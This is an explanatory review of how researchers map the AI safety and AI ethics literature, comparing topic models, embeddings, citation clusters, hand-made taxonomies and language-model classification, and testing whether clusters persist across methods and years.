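For the ethics half of the corpus, they took all papers since 2018 from the proceedings of the field's two main conferences, AIES (833 papers) and FAccT (937), excluding talk and workshop proposals. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they began the safety half with 383 papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. They added 1,397 papers by individual researchers and by 35 laboratories and other organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They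 left out papers that did not focus on safety or dealt with a single application, such as electrical grids. The search ended on 9 July 2025 and gave 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, each represented by its title and abstract.

Word frequencies differed between ethics and safety papers as one would expect. Words about racial disparity, injustice, recourse and facial recognition appeared almost only in ethics papers, while words about catastrophic risk, backdoors and sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding interpretable features inside a model) appeared almost only in safety papers. Ethics papers more often used words about bias and fairness, and safety papers more often used words about reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and robustness.

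Some of this contrast probably comes from how the authors chose the papers. They picked the safety papers by organization, which brought in general machine learning work such as *Consistency Models*, a paper on generating images quickly that they later filed under malicious deepfakes. "Self-supervised learning", a general training technique, also appears among the terms found only in the safety papers. They picked the ethics papers by conference, which brought in a 2018 paper on making reinforcement learning agents less greedy. The word lists therefore partly compare the output of technical laboratories with that of two interdisciplinary conferences.

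The paper's Appendix A contains three term maps and three BERTopic maps, one of each kind for ethics, for safety and for both together. The term maps show only the third of terms that VOSviewer rated most relevant, out of those that occur at least four times. The BERTopic maps show each paper as a dot coloured by topic, with topic labels from class-based tf-idf. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew no findings from the six maps because they considered the groups too broad for comparing particular risks or remedies.

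### Are safety papers moving towards ethics?

The authors did draw a finding from the embeddings. They embedded every paper with Sentence-BERT and used cosine similarity to calculate three averages for each year:

- the similarity of each safety paper to each ethics paper from the same year
- the similarity of that year's ethics papers to the average of the whole safety corpus
- the similarity of that year's safety papers to the average of the whole ethics corpus

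The two fields became more similar over time. Safety papers moved closer to the ethics average, but ethics papers did not move closer to the safety average in the same way.

A simplified case shows how movement in only one field produces this pattern. Suppose all ethics papers point in the same direction in both of two years, while safety papers are at 60° to them in the first year and 40° in the second. The similarity of safety papers to the ethics average rises from 0.50 to 0.77. The safety average across both years is at 50°, so the similarity of ethics papers to it stays at 0.64.

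Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields may be converging in meaning, but warn that AI writing tools may have contributed recently by making scientific prose more uniform. If the tools had pushed both fields towards the same style, ethics papers should also have moved towards the safety average, unless they were already closer to that style. The one-sided result is therefore some evidence that the tools are not the whole explanation. Any rise in similarity before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be stronger evidence, because few researchers used such tools before then.

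A change in the mix of safety papers could also produce the trend. The list of organizations includes several that publish on policy and some that are only a few years old, such as the UK AI Security Institute. If policy papers make up a growing share of the safety corpus, its average would move towards ethics even if no researcher changed subject. An analyst could test this by calculating the trend separately for technical and policy papers, using the study's hand-assigned categories.

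### Topics as preparation for reading

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the maps to draft lists of risks and remedies, which they refined together over three rounds. One of them then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risk categories and up to three remedy categories. To limit bias, they randomized the order of the papers and shuffled the categories for each one. The annotator categorized every paper twice, first with the list for its own field and then with both lists, so that they could count safety papers that dealt with ethics problems and ethics papers that dealt with safety problems.

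Reading the papers showed differences that shared words would hide. For example, AI ethics and AI safety researchers both write about interpretability, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations that help people understand or contest a decision, while safety researchers want to monitor and control a system. A topic model could easily put both kinds of paper under "explanation". According to the study, topic modelling finds patterns in which words occur together but can't fully capture what a text argues for.

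The hand coding isn't an independent check on the maps, because its categories came partly from them. The authors might not have created a category for a subject that was missing from both the maps and the earlier reviews they drew on.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* used topic models both before and after people read the papers. The researchers started with 37,260 entries from 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They kept English abstracts from papers with at least two of seven keywords, such as "align", "moral" and "prefer", which left 1,089. They ran BERTopic, set to produce 20 topics, and removed ten topics that seemed unrelated to alignment, such as medical applications and machine translation. This left 790 papers, of which annotators judged 497 to be about alignment. The researchers surveyed the 281 of these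 that dealt with social questions and only with text.

Removing ten BERTopic topics cut the annotators' reading by about a quarter. BERTopic left 285 of the 1,089 papers unassigned, and the researchers sensibly kept all of these for people to judge. The paper gives the number removed as 373, but the ten topics contain 298 papers, which roughly fits the 790 that remained.

The settings give some reason for caution about what the filter removed. The researchers set UMAP to two neighbours per document. BERTopic normally uses 15, and the 2022 alignment map became unstable below 40. The discarded topics included one on agents and sequential decisions and one on users' preferences. Some of their papers may well have been about alignment, but nobody reports having read a sample of the 298 to check.

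After the reading, the researchers ran a second topic model on the 281 surveyed papers. It used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of word weights per document as the product of two smaller tables. One gives the weight of each topic in each document, and the other gives the weight of each word in each topic. No weight is negative, so a topic can add to a document's word weights but not subtract from them. The analyst chooses the number of topics, which was ten in this case.

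This topic model was most useful for the papers that gave the annotators the least information. The annotators' most common label for what a paper wanted AI systems to align with was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 of the 281 papers. The model still assigned each of these to a topic based on its wording, such as one of the two topics about learning from preferences and feedback, which together contained 75 papers.

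The annotators' labels and the model's topics also group the papers differently. Annotators labelled 62 papers as safety papers, but the topic on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other harmful behaviour contains only 32 papers, so at least 30 of the safety papers must be in other topics. The labels are based on a paper's aim, while the topics also depend on its method and vocabulary. A paper that uses preference training to make a model safer can therefore reasonably have a safety label but appear in a topic about preferences.

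### Agent foundations without the forum posts

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because such posts usually lack useful metadata. This is understandable in a study of titles and abstracts, but it leaves out more of agent foundations than of most subjects, since that work appears mainly on the Alignment Forum.

Including MIRI only partly makes up for the loss, because the corpus contains its papers but not its researchers' posts. The corpus includes *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and two others, on how to build a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. But Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two of the most frequent authors in the 2022 foundations cluster, both worked at MIRI, and most of their documents in that cluster were probably forum posts.

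The hand coding gives a rough idea of what remains. Of the 1,780 safety papers, 74 are coded as decision theory, 32 as the formal theory of corrigibility, 31 as bounded rationality (reasoning with limited resources), 66 as game-theoretic models and 145 as mathematical foundations for machine learning and agents. Since a paper could have up to three categories, these counts represent between 145 and 348 papers, or 8% to 20% of the safety corpus, compared with 31% for the foundations cluster on the 2022 map. Agent foundations itself must have a smaller share than this range suggests, because the largest of these categories also covers the theory of ordinary machine learning.

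A subject with few papers can be missing from a word-based map. A phrase that occurs in hundreds of posts but only three papers would fall below the term maps' threshold of four. BERTopic could leave a handful of similar theory papers unassigned or merge them with game theory. A map without an agent foundations topic would therefore be weak evidence of how much of that research exists.

Adding the omitted posts about idealized reasoners would probably also make the safety corpus look further from ethics, because they share little vocabulary with papers on fairness. Their effect on the trend is harder to predict because it depends on how the share of theory posts in safety work changed from year to year.

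### Topic tools for LessWrong

*Interactive exploration of LessWrong and other large collections of documents* covers 20,748 LessWrong articles, the kind of text that the safety-ethics map lacks. The paper represents each article as the average of its words' vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every context. It links each article to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and divides the resulting network with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. It then divides each group again and picks keywords with tf-idf.

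One of the main clusters had keywords closely related to decision theory, the next was about rationality, and others covered subjects as distant as cryonics. This is relevant to the gap on the 2022 map because all the texts come from a single website, so the difference between posts and papers can't have produced the decision-theory cluster. The embeddings also weren't based on citations, unlike SPECTER's.

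The tool is less helpful for judging whether decision theory is separate from machine learning. The decision-theory cluster contains a sub-cluster that had been growing in popularity, with the keywords "agent", "human" and "model". Those words suggest general writing about AI alignment, so theory and other alignment work may look like one subject on a site that also discusses diets and memory.

The tool also picked up groups that have little to do with ideas. Recurring threads formed about a dozen small, dense clouds because their announcements reuse nearly the same text each time. Clustering forum posts by density would probably produce these threads as some of the clearest topics, so an analyst should remove them first.

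## Groupings made from citations, by hand and by language models

Researchers can also group papers without comparing their wording, by following citations, sorting the papers by hand, or having a language model put each paper into a category. If a group on a text-based map also appears with one of these methods, it is less likely to be an accident of vocabulary.

### Clusters of papers that cite one another

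The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University maintains the Map of Science, which groups scientific publications by the citations between them. The map combines several large databases, including Web of Science, arXiv and a Chinese collection, so it covers far more than alignment. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched this map for safety research.

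They began with three areas from existing overviews of the field: robustness (keeping systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability and reward learning. For each area they listed keywords, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning". They left out "distributional shift" because it is common in many parts of machine learning. They then selected the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers.

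Toner and Acharya then read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each cluster. They dropped clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of these, large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within ten percentage points. They discarded clusters with a share below 40%, and the remaining eight contained 15,197 papers.

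| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share of relevant papers in each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |

Toner and Acharya started from clusters, which let them find papers that a keyword search would have missed. A paper on corrupting a model's training data might contain none of the keywords, but it would still be in the right cluster if it cited the same work as the other papers there. However, this method leaves out relevant papers in other clusters. They expected, for example, that some reward-learning papers were in clusters about reinforcement learning in general.

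All five clusters that failed the last test came from the interpretability search. One mixed a few interpretability papers with work on negotiation and English classes and had no apparent theme. Citation clusters can therefore be as hard to name as clusters formed from wording.

The reward-learning estimates are the least certain. For one cluster of 1,352 papers, Toner and Acharya estimate that 81% are relevant in the main text and 56% in an appendix. Sampling error alone can't explain that gap. One figure may be a mistake, or they may have changed what they counted as relevant. They were unsure about imitation learning, in which a robot copies behaviour it has observed, and included it as a borderline case. About 72% of the papers in the three clusters are relevant using the main text's figures, and about 63% using the appendix's. All three clusters pass the 40% threshold either way.

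### How these clusters compare with the 2022 map

The reward-learning clusters closely resemble the agent alignment group on the map by Kirchner and colleagues. All three are mainly about robots that learn from people. Two of their three most cited papers are early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, one by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng and one by Ng and Stuart Russell. Abbeel and Russell are also among the most frequent authors in agent alignment. This agreement is evidence that the group exists, though the two methods aren't fully independent because SPECTER was trained on citations.

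Toner and Acharya also thought that much of this work had little to do with safety, because many of the researchers wanted robots to respond better to individual users. This is another reason to name the cluster "reinforcement learning" rather than "agent alignment".

Clustering by citations divides the subjects near tool alignment more finely than the 2022 map does. The largest of the eight clusters, with 4,406 papers, deals almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Two other clusters cover interpretability, which has no cluster in the 2022 map. Toner and Acharya identified their clusters before August 2021, so many interpretability papers that cited one another already existed when Kirchner and colleagues collected their texts. The subject may be missing from their map because they collected too few of these papers or because five clusters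 were too few to show it.

The databases behind the Map of Science do not include the Alignment Forum, so the citation clusters can't confirm or refute the three clusters made up mostly of forum posts (alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance).

### A cluster on AI risks and futures

Toner and Acharya also noticed a cluster of 1,268 papers that their search had excluded because fewer than half were AI papers. The cluster, which they describe as a "grab bag", includes philosophical writing on AI risk and superintelligence, a little technical safety research, and papers on public attitudes to AI and on futurism. They judged 41% of it relevant to safety.

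The most cited work in it, by a wide margin, is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The second is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues turned general worries about AI into technical problems. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* follow.

This cluster is closer to AI governance than to alignment foundations, but it matches neither well. Like the governance cluster, it includes broad discussion of what advanced AI could do to society, but its description doesn't include policy or military questions, which are central to governance. The description also doesn't include decision theory or logic, and none of the four most cited works is about either subject. The cluster may include formal papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because their authors often wrote about superintelligence, but these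 would probably be a small part of it.

Citations are better evidence than wording of whether a group is insular. This cluster suggests that people who write about AI risk in general mostly cite one another and a few popular books. But machine-learning researchers wrote its second most cited work for their colleagues, so the group is not completely insular.

The absence of a foundations cluster among the eight is not very informative, because a group of papers in mathematics or philosophy would have failed the 50% rule, as this one did. Also, only a few of the keywords, such as "corrigibility", came from that part of the field.

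### How an update replaced the clusters

CSET updated the Map of Science in August 2021, six months before Toner and Acharya published, and the clusters they used no longer existed in their original form. Clusters can change because new papers keep citing old ones. For example, if fifty new papers each cite work on both adversarial examples and corrupted training data, separate clusters on these subjects may merge, although none of the older papers has changed. A paper's SPECTER embedding stays the same when new papers come out, though k-means may still move the border between clusters.

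For each original cluster, Toner and Acharya could only give the number of the most similar cluster on the new map. Cluster 3735, with 4,406 papers on adversarial examples, corresponds most closely to cluster 2381. Toner and Acharya call the matches "fairly similar" but don't report how many papers each pair shares. Every old cluster has a closest match, even if its papers are now scattered over ten new ones, so the list of matches doesn't show how well the old clusters stayed together. Checking the 96% estimate would require the original list of papers.

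### Taxonomies made by hand

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third edition of an annual list of research agendas. Arb Research groups papers into an agenda if they have similar methods or aims, or come from the same leaders and collaborators. An embedding model can't apply the last criterion, because its only input is the text.

The first edition, from 2023, had four main branches: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. It put each piece of work in one place. In 2025 Arb Research replaced the split between understanding and control with one between "black-box" methods, which work on a model's behaviour, and "white-box" methods, which examine its internals. Work can now appear in several places. Hand-made categories therefore change between years too, in this case partly because the editors chose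 a better way to divide the same subjects.

The team also tried automated clustering and reported only that it "wasn't very good". This is weak evidence against clustering because they didn't give the method, the settings or an example of what went wrong, but it shows that experienced readers of the field did not find the groups useful. The team also asked a language model to revise the taxonomy to fit the papers, and were unhappy with the result.

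A third taxonomy, by the postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, has 31 categories. The table below matches all three taxonomies with the 2022 clusters. The matches are approximate because they compare the categories' definitions rather than the documents in them. When a category could go in two places, the table mostly follows Leech and colleagues, who put reward learning and assistance games (in which an AI system helps a person whose goals it doesn't fully know) under agent alignment.

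| Cluster of 2022 | First edition of the review (2023) | Arb Research (2025) | Postdoctoral researcher's taxonomy (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Reward learning; imitation learning | Safety of reinforcement learning; assistance games | Safe reinforcement learning and control |
| Alignment foundations | Theory: agency, corrigibility, how AI systems represent the world | Theory: agent foundations, corrigibility, natural abstractions | Agent foundations |
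| Tool alignment | Prosaic alignment (adjusting a model by training on its outputs) | Iterative alignment (much the same) | Adversarial attacks and defences; distributional shift |
| Value alignment | Social instincts as a model for AI | Written specifications of values; whose values to follow | Value learning and specification |
| AI governance | No counterpart | No counterpart | Societal impact, covered briefly |
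| No counterpart | Interpretability | White-box safety | Mechanistic interpretability |
| No counterpart | Evaluations | Evaluations | Benchmarking; red-teaming |
| No counterpart | Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | Weak-to-strong generalization; debate between AI systems | Scalable oversight |
| No counterpart | Cooperation between AI systems | Multi-agent research | Multi-agent alignment |

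Alignment foundations has the clearest counterpart in all three groupings, which supports the view that it is a distinct subject. However, the postdoctoral researcher lists it beside formal verification (proving that a program meets a specification), while Arb Research lists it beside corrigibility. Tool alignment and value alignment are harder to place. For example, training a chatbot on human feedback falls under value learning in the postdoctoral researcher's taxonomy but under iterative alignment in Arb Research's.

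Both editions of the review deliberately leave out policy work, so the empty governance cells don't mean the editors doubt that governance is a subject. Evaluations and scalable oversight may lack clusters partly because much of the work on them appeared after 2022. Timing is a weaker explanation for interpretability, given the citation clusters.

The size of a subject also depends on what people count. In the 2025 edition, the theory branch has 65 of about 826 entries, or 8%, compared with 202 for white-box safety and 183 for evaluations. Alignment foundations had 31% of the documents in 2022. Arb Research lists only selected outputs, while the 2022 map included every forum post, so the figures don't show how much the share fell. The first edition also estimated how many people worked on each agenda, with about 1,000 on prosaic alignment and two on natural abstractions, the idea that many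 different minds learn similar concepts.

The team used language models to filter links and to extract and sort details of the papers, then checked the results, but some mistakes remained. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, pointed out that three of its listed papers had titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work. A critique listed in the same place had neither a real title nor a working link. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. Errors like these would matter to anyone using the list to test a clustering, since titles are part of an embedding model's input.

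### Conference papers sorted by a language model

In 2026 a small team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine-learning conferences. Based on the title and abstract, the model labeled each paper as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It labeled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and sorted each of those into one of 17 subdomains.

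| Year | Safety research as a share of all papers | Number on safety | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The team adjusted its instructions to the model until the results seemed fair, and published them with the model's reasoning for every paper. It did not report how often the model agreed with human readers. If the model had wrongly accepted the same fraction of papers every year, that fraction could hardly exceed 0.33%, the total share it accepted in 2019. At that rate, about 186 of the 2,328 accepted papers would be mistakes, far too few to explain the rise. However, the error rate could have grown as more ordinary papers dealt with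 chatbots and came to resemble safety research. Having people label a few hundred papers near the border between safety and reliability would show whether this happened.

Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. These totals mostly describe recent work, because 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. Between 2020 and 2022, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain, which matches its prominence among the citation clusters.

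These counts depend heavily on definitions. Toner and Acharya found 4,406 papers in a single cluster on adversarial examples, about fifteen times the model's total for adversarial robustness. They searched a much wider literature, but the 2026 team also defined safety more narrowly, emphasizing advanced systems and misalignment. The 2026 team classed explainability under truthfulness and reliability, whereas Toner and Acharya used it as a keyword for interpretability.

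Agent foundations has 27 papers and policy and governance has 26, each about 1% of the total. An obvious reason for the low agent foundations count is that theorists often publish on forums, and the team warned that conferences miss much of the field. The result fits the claim that foundations work is poorly integrated with machine learning, but we can't tell from it how much of that work exists.

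The growth came mostly from outside the organizations known for safety research. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organization or funder on the team's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers the team could check for 2026. A corpus chosen by organization, as part of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's was, would probably miss most of the recent conference papers.

### Papers that Claude read and tagged

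The database built with the language model Claude covers papers since 2020. A citation search found about 8,000 papers, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as safety research. It summarized and tagged each one so that people or other AI systems could search for a particular method or dataset.

The author first used Claude Opus 4.6 to read and tag the papers, then switched to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, which read about 70% of them. The two models may have applied the tags differently, and the author did not report checking this by giving both the same papers. The author also advised against putting much trust in the novelty and usefulness scores Claude gave each paper.

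Both projects are classification, since people chose the categories and the model assigned papers to them. Unlike clustering, this can show that a subject has very few papers. Among the conference papers, nine are about control (getting useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its developers) and two are about AI welfare. BERTopic's default minimum of ten documents per topic would have hidden both subjects. But a paper on a subject that nobody included would end up in the nearest available category.

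One reader of the database thought that "adversarial robustness" was too broad and wanted separate tags for different ways of attacking a model, such as those that use its internals and those that use only its answers. Another suggested clustering the embeddings of all the papers and having a language model summarize each cluster, but worried that this would be extremely slow. It probably wouldn't be, since k-means can cluster 4,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each in seconds on an ordinary computer. The language model could summarize each cluster by reading the papers closest to its centre, because the centre itself is only a list of numbers.

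A third reader, who works on StampyAI's code, wanted Claude to distinguish research on making current systems behave well from research on aligning a system far more capable than people. Two papers could differ in this way while using the same methods and nearly the same words. A clustering algorithm would probably group them together, and a language model could separate them only if someone first defined the difference.

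## Whether the clusters persist when the method or the year changes

Clusters can change with the algorithm's random starting centres, the analyst's settings, the clustering method, or changes in the literature itself over the years. A cluster that survives one of these changes may not survive the others. Even if a hundred runs of k-means from different starting centres all found an agent foundations cluster, a topic model might not find it, and it might be missing from a map of the 2026 literature.

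A cluster can fail to persist for several reasons. One that comes and goes with the random start is probably an accident of the calculation. One that appears only when the analyst asks for eight groups may be a real subject that is too small to appear among five. If only one method finds a cluster, it may reflect what that method measures, such as wording or citations. If a cluster disappears after some years, researchers may have stopped working on the subject, in which case the map is correct.

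### The adjusted Rand index

Analysts can't compare two divisions by their cluster numbers, because cluster 2 in one run may be cluster 4 in the next. The adjusted Rand index avoids the problem by looking at pairs of documents. Let *a* be the number of pairs that both divisions put together, *P* the number that the first division puts together, *Q* the number that the second puts together and *N* the number of all possible pairs. The index is

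ARI = (*a* − *PQ*/*N*) / ((*P* + *Q*)/2 − *PQ*/*N*).

The term *PQ*/*N* is the number of shared pairs expected by chance if the cluster sizes stay fixed, and (*P* + *Q*)/2 is the maximum.

Suppose one run divides six documents into abc and def, and another divides them into abd and cef. Six documents make 15 pairs, and each division keeps six of those pairs together. Only two pairs, ab and ef, are together in both. Chance alone would give 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4 on average and the maximum is 6, so the adjusted Rand index is (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4), or about −0.11.

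Swapping just c and d lowers the score to −0.11. There are only ten ways to divide six documents into two groups of three. One matches abc and def exactly and scores 1, and the other nine each score −0.11, so the average over all ten is exactly 0.

A high score for a whole map can hide the loss of one cluster. If a new run on the 2022 alignment texts merged all 383 AI governance documents with the 670 on value alignment and changed nothing else, the index would still be about 0.86. Analysts therefore also need a score for each cluster, such as the Jaccard index, which divides the number of documents that two clusters share by the number that are in either. Governance would score 383 / 1,053, or 0.36, against its closest match.

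### What the 2022 team tested

Kirchner and colleagues reported that k-means was robust when they repeated it, but they gave no score or number of runs. The software package they used, scikit-learn, ran k-means from ten starts by default at that time and kept the best result, so they probably compared only these best results. This hides how much single starts differ.

For their other check, they added the 4,621 papers their classifier had found to the original documents and redrew the UMAP map with all 7,822. They coloured the original documents by their old clusters and the new papers grey. The colours still occupied separate regions, and the team concluded that its clustering "remains stable".

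If the new papers had been close to documents from several clusters, they could have pulled those clusters together and mixed the colours. That didn't happen, so the old groups probably weren't separate on the map merely because the collection lacked the papers between them.

The team did not rerun the clustering. The old documents kept their embeddings and their cluster labels, which were calculated without the new papers. The new papers make up 59% of the enlarged collection, and none of them has a cluster.

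Old clusters can stay apart on a plot even when a new clustering merges them. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, k-means with two clusters separates the low numbers from the high ones. If each group gets its own colour and 20, 21, 22 and 23 are added in grey, the two old colours are still in different places on the number line. But running k-means again with two clusters puts all six old numbers in one cluster and the four new ones in the other. The total squared distance to the cluster means is then 105, compared with about 236 for keeping 1, 2 and 3 apart from everything else. In the same way, a collection in which one subject grows quickly can lose its older distinctions unless the analyst also raises *k*.

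The team did not compare the old clusters with new ones, but could easily have done so by running k-means on all 7,822 documents and calculating the adjusted Rand index between the old and new clusters of the 3,201 old documents.

### Repeated results can repeat a mistake

Random starts affect some methods more than others. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard implementations of topic clustering often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. The paper presents a rival method, so its authors had a reason to look for weaknesses in existing ones, and the figure is better taken as a warning than as a typical value.

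Some analysts avoid the variation by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* set it to 42 for the topic model of its surveyed papers. Others can then reproduce the ten topics exactly, but that does not show whether another seed would give the same ones. The risk of getting different topics is probably small here, because the model computed its starting point from the data instead of drawing it at random.

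Even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that the topics are right. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Repeatability is not recovery* by generating texts from known topics. They used the process that latent Dirichlet allocation assumes to produce 50 collections of documents from the same ten topics. For every number of topics from 5 to 20, they then fitted the model 50 times to each collection, with a different seed each time.

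The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. The test also favored the model, because the texts followed the model's assumptions, which real papers and forum posts do not.

Magsarjav and colleagues combined the average and variance of the similarity between topics into a measure of instability, where 0 is ideal. In practice the average determines nearly all of the score. If the similarity scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is only 0.01 and the instability is 0.2002, compared with 0.2 if there were no variation. The measure gave a signal near the true number of ten topics, but its strength depended on how the topics overlapped and how the researchers compared them. On a standard collection of newsgroup messages with 20 labelled categories, two ways of comparing the topics' top ten words indicated about 20 topics,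 while a comparison of all the word probabilities showed a different pattern.

K-means can return the same wrong clusters on every run, because the solution with the lowest total squared distance can ignore the clearest gap in the data. So if Kirchner and colleagues' clusters really are the same on every run, this rules out an accident of the random starting points, but it is not evidence that the five groups correspond to subfields.

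### Changing the settings

In *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, Compton (2025) ran BERTopic 1,140 times on a large and a small collection of sentences, randomly varying the number of neighbours UMAP uses and two minimum sizes for clusters and topics. Of the 1,140 results, 301 (26%) were distinct.

On the large collection, the number of sentences BERTopic left without a topic ranged from 41,846 to 62,180. The size of the twentieth-largest topic ranged from 117 to 1,421 sentences. The true range is probably wider, because Compton did not keep results with fewer than 20 topics.

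The 26% is harder to interpret. Compton treated two results as the same model if they left the same number of sentences unassigned, but two runs could do that and still group the sentences differently. Runs with different random starts should also rarely leave exactly the same number unassigned out of some 56,000, so many of the repeats may come from runs that shared a seed. If so, the experiment mostly measured the effect of settings. Compton also says k-means returns the same result on every run once the analyst has chosen *k*, which is true only if the starting centres are the same too.

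His most useful finding for maps of alignment research is that the topics' names stayed fairly consistent while the clusters they labeled changed. He saw this partly as a sign that BERTopic is resilient and partly as a problem, since the names may not reflect real shifts in the clusters' contents. A reader who finds "AI governance" on two maps therefore can't assume it covers the same documents on both.

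*Whose fairness?* (2026) is a good model of how to report such choices. It maps 692 papers on bias in AI and gives the embedding model, the settings for UMAP and the clustering algorithm, and the number of papers left out (eight). Its four clusters agree with five subject areas assigned by hand at an adjusted Rand index of 0.53. The paper also repeats the analysis with UMAP's default settings, which were not chosen with those areas in mind. This second run matters because trying many settings and keeping the one that best fits the expected answer inflates the score.

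The most important setting for the alignment map is *k*, the number of clusters. Kirchner and colleagues chose it with the elbow method, which can suggest five clusters even in data that have none. Showing several values of *k* would let readers see which groups depend on the level of detail. Matt Brooks did this for Effective Altruism Forum posts, using 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters. A less obvious setting is the length of the text used as a post's abstract, since some posts on the 2022 map contributed two paragraphs and others five.

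### The same papers, grouped by different methods

The most thorough comparison of methods comes from astronomy. Several teams that map scientific literature applied their own methods to the same 111,616 astrophysics papers from 2003 to 2010, and published the results in a journal issue on the theme "Same Data, Different Results". *Comparison of topic extraction approaches and their results* (Velden, Boyack and colleagues, 2017) compares eight of the resulting maps, which have between 11 and 555 topics.

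They measured agreement with normalized mutual information, which measures how well a paper's cluster on one map predicts its cluster on another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Unlike the adjusted Rand index, it is not corrected for chance. They left out one map whose topics overlapped. The median score across the remaining 21 pairs of maps was 0.36. The table shows some of these pairs.

| What the two maps used to relate papers | Clustering algorithms | Agreement |
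|---|---|---|
| Direct citations on both | Different | 0.63 |
| Words, authors, journals and references on both | Different (one was k-means) | 0.52 |
| Direct citations on one; words, authors, journals and references on the other | Different | 0.52 |
| Shared references on one; shared references and words on the other | Same | 0.33 |
| Shared references and words on one; a citation map of all science on the other | Different | 0.24 |

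Changing the algorithm while keeping the same information about the papers gave fairly similar maps. Adding words to shared references changed the map a great deal, even with the same algorithm and almost the same number of topics (13 and 11). In the third row, however, two maps with quite different information agreed as well as two that shared it, so the pattern is not a firm rule. If it carries over to alignment research, replacing k-means with another algorithm would probably matter less than replacing SPECTER or adding citations.

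Two of the maps separated papers on inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe, from papers on dark energy, which drives the expansion today, while the others grouped them together. Velden and colleagues point out that the two phenomena are distinct but linked by some theories, so either choice could help a reader. Papers on planets around other stars also moved between clusters. The map that used only shared references grouped them mostly with research on stars, which astronomers observe to find such planets. When the method also counted words, some of them moved towards research on our own solar system because they used the term "planets". A paper that applies decision theory to reinforcement learning could move between alignment clusters for similar reasons.

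Three of the citation maps also left out about 9% of the collection because those papers had no citation links to the main body of the literature. The word-based maps put most of these papers in a single topic, apparently about space missions. Alignment Forum posts often have no formal references, so a citation map could lose the foundations cluster in the same way. Someone comparing it with a word-based map might then wrongly conclude that the cluster was an artefact of wording.

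Velden and colleagues also found 4,289 sets of papers that were in the same topic on all eight maps. The 13 largest sets contained about 21% of the collection, and nearly every major area of astrophysics had at least one. These sets give a more limited but more reliable description of a field than any single map, because they identify a core for each subject without fixing its borders.

The teams did not regard the differences as errors to eliminate. In *Topic identification challenge*, Boyack, Glänzel and colleagues (2017) invited others to work on the same papers and asked them to explain why their method produced its particular result. They did not ask for the best division, which they believe does not exist.

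### Matching clusters between years

An analyst who clusters the literature again in a later year has to work out which new cluster, if any, continues an old one. The simplest way is to cluster old and new documents together and see where the old ones end up. Suppose 320 of the 593 documents in the tool alignment cluster end up in a new cluster on training language models and 240 in one on the robustness of image classifiers. If few other old documents join them in either cluster, tool alignment has split. If most of tool alignment and most of agent alignment end up in the same new cluster, they have merged. If nearly all 593 documents stay together but the typical words change from "GPT" and "classifier" to "assistant" and "tool", the cluster has persisted and only its name is out of date.

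Looking only for each old cluster's closest match, as in the list for CSET's dissolved citation clusters, would miss these differences.

If two analyses have no documents in common, for instance because one covers texts up to 2022 and the other only later ones, the analyst can compare the clusters' centres or their typical words. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) compared runs in a table, and the same kind of table can be used to compare years. Each row is a topic from one run, each column is a topic from another, and each cell contains their similarity. A row with two high scores suggests a split, and a column with two suggests a merger. But comparing word lists can fail when the vocabulary changes. If two lists of ten typical words share six, their Jaccard index is 6/14, or 0.43, even if the same researchers are working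 on the same problem.

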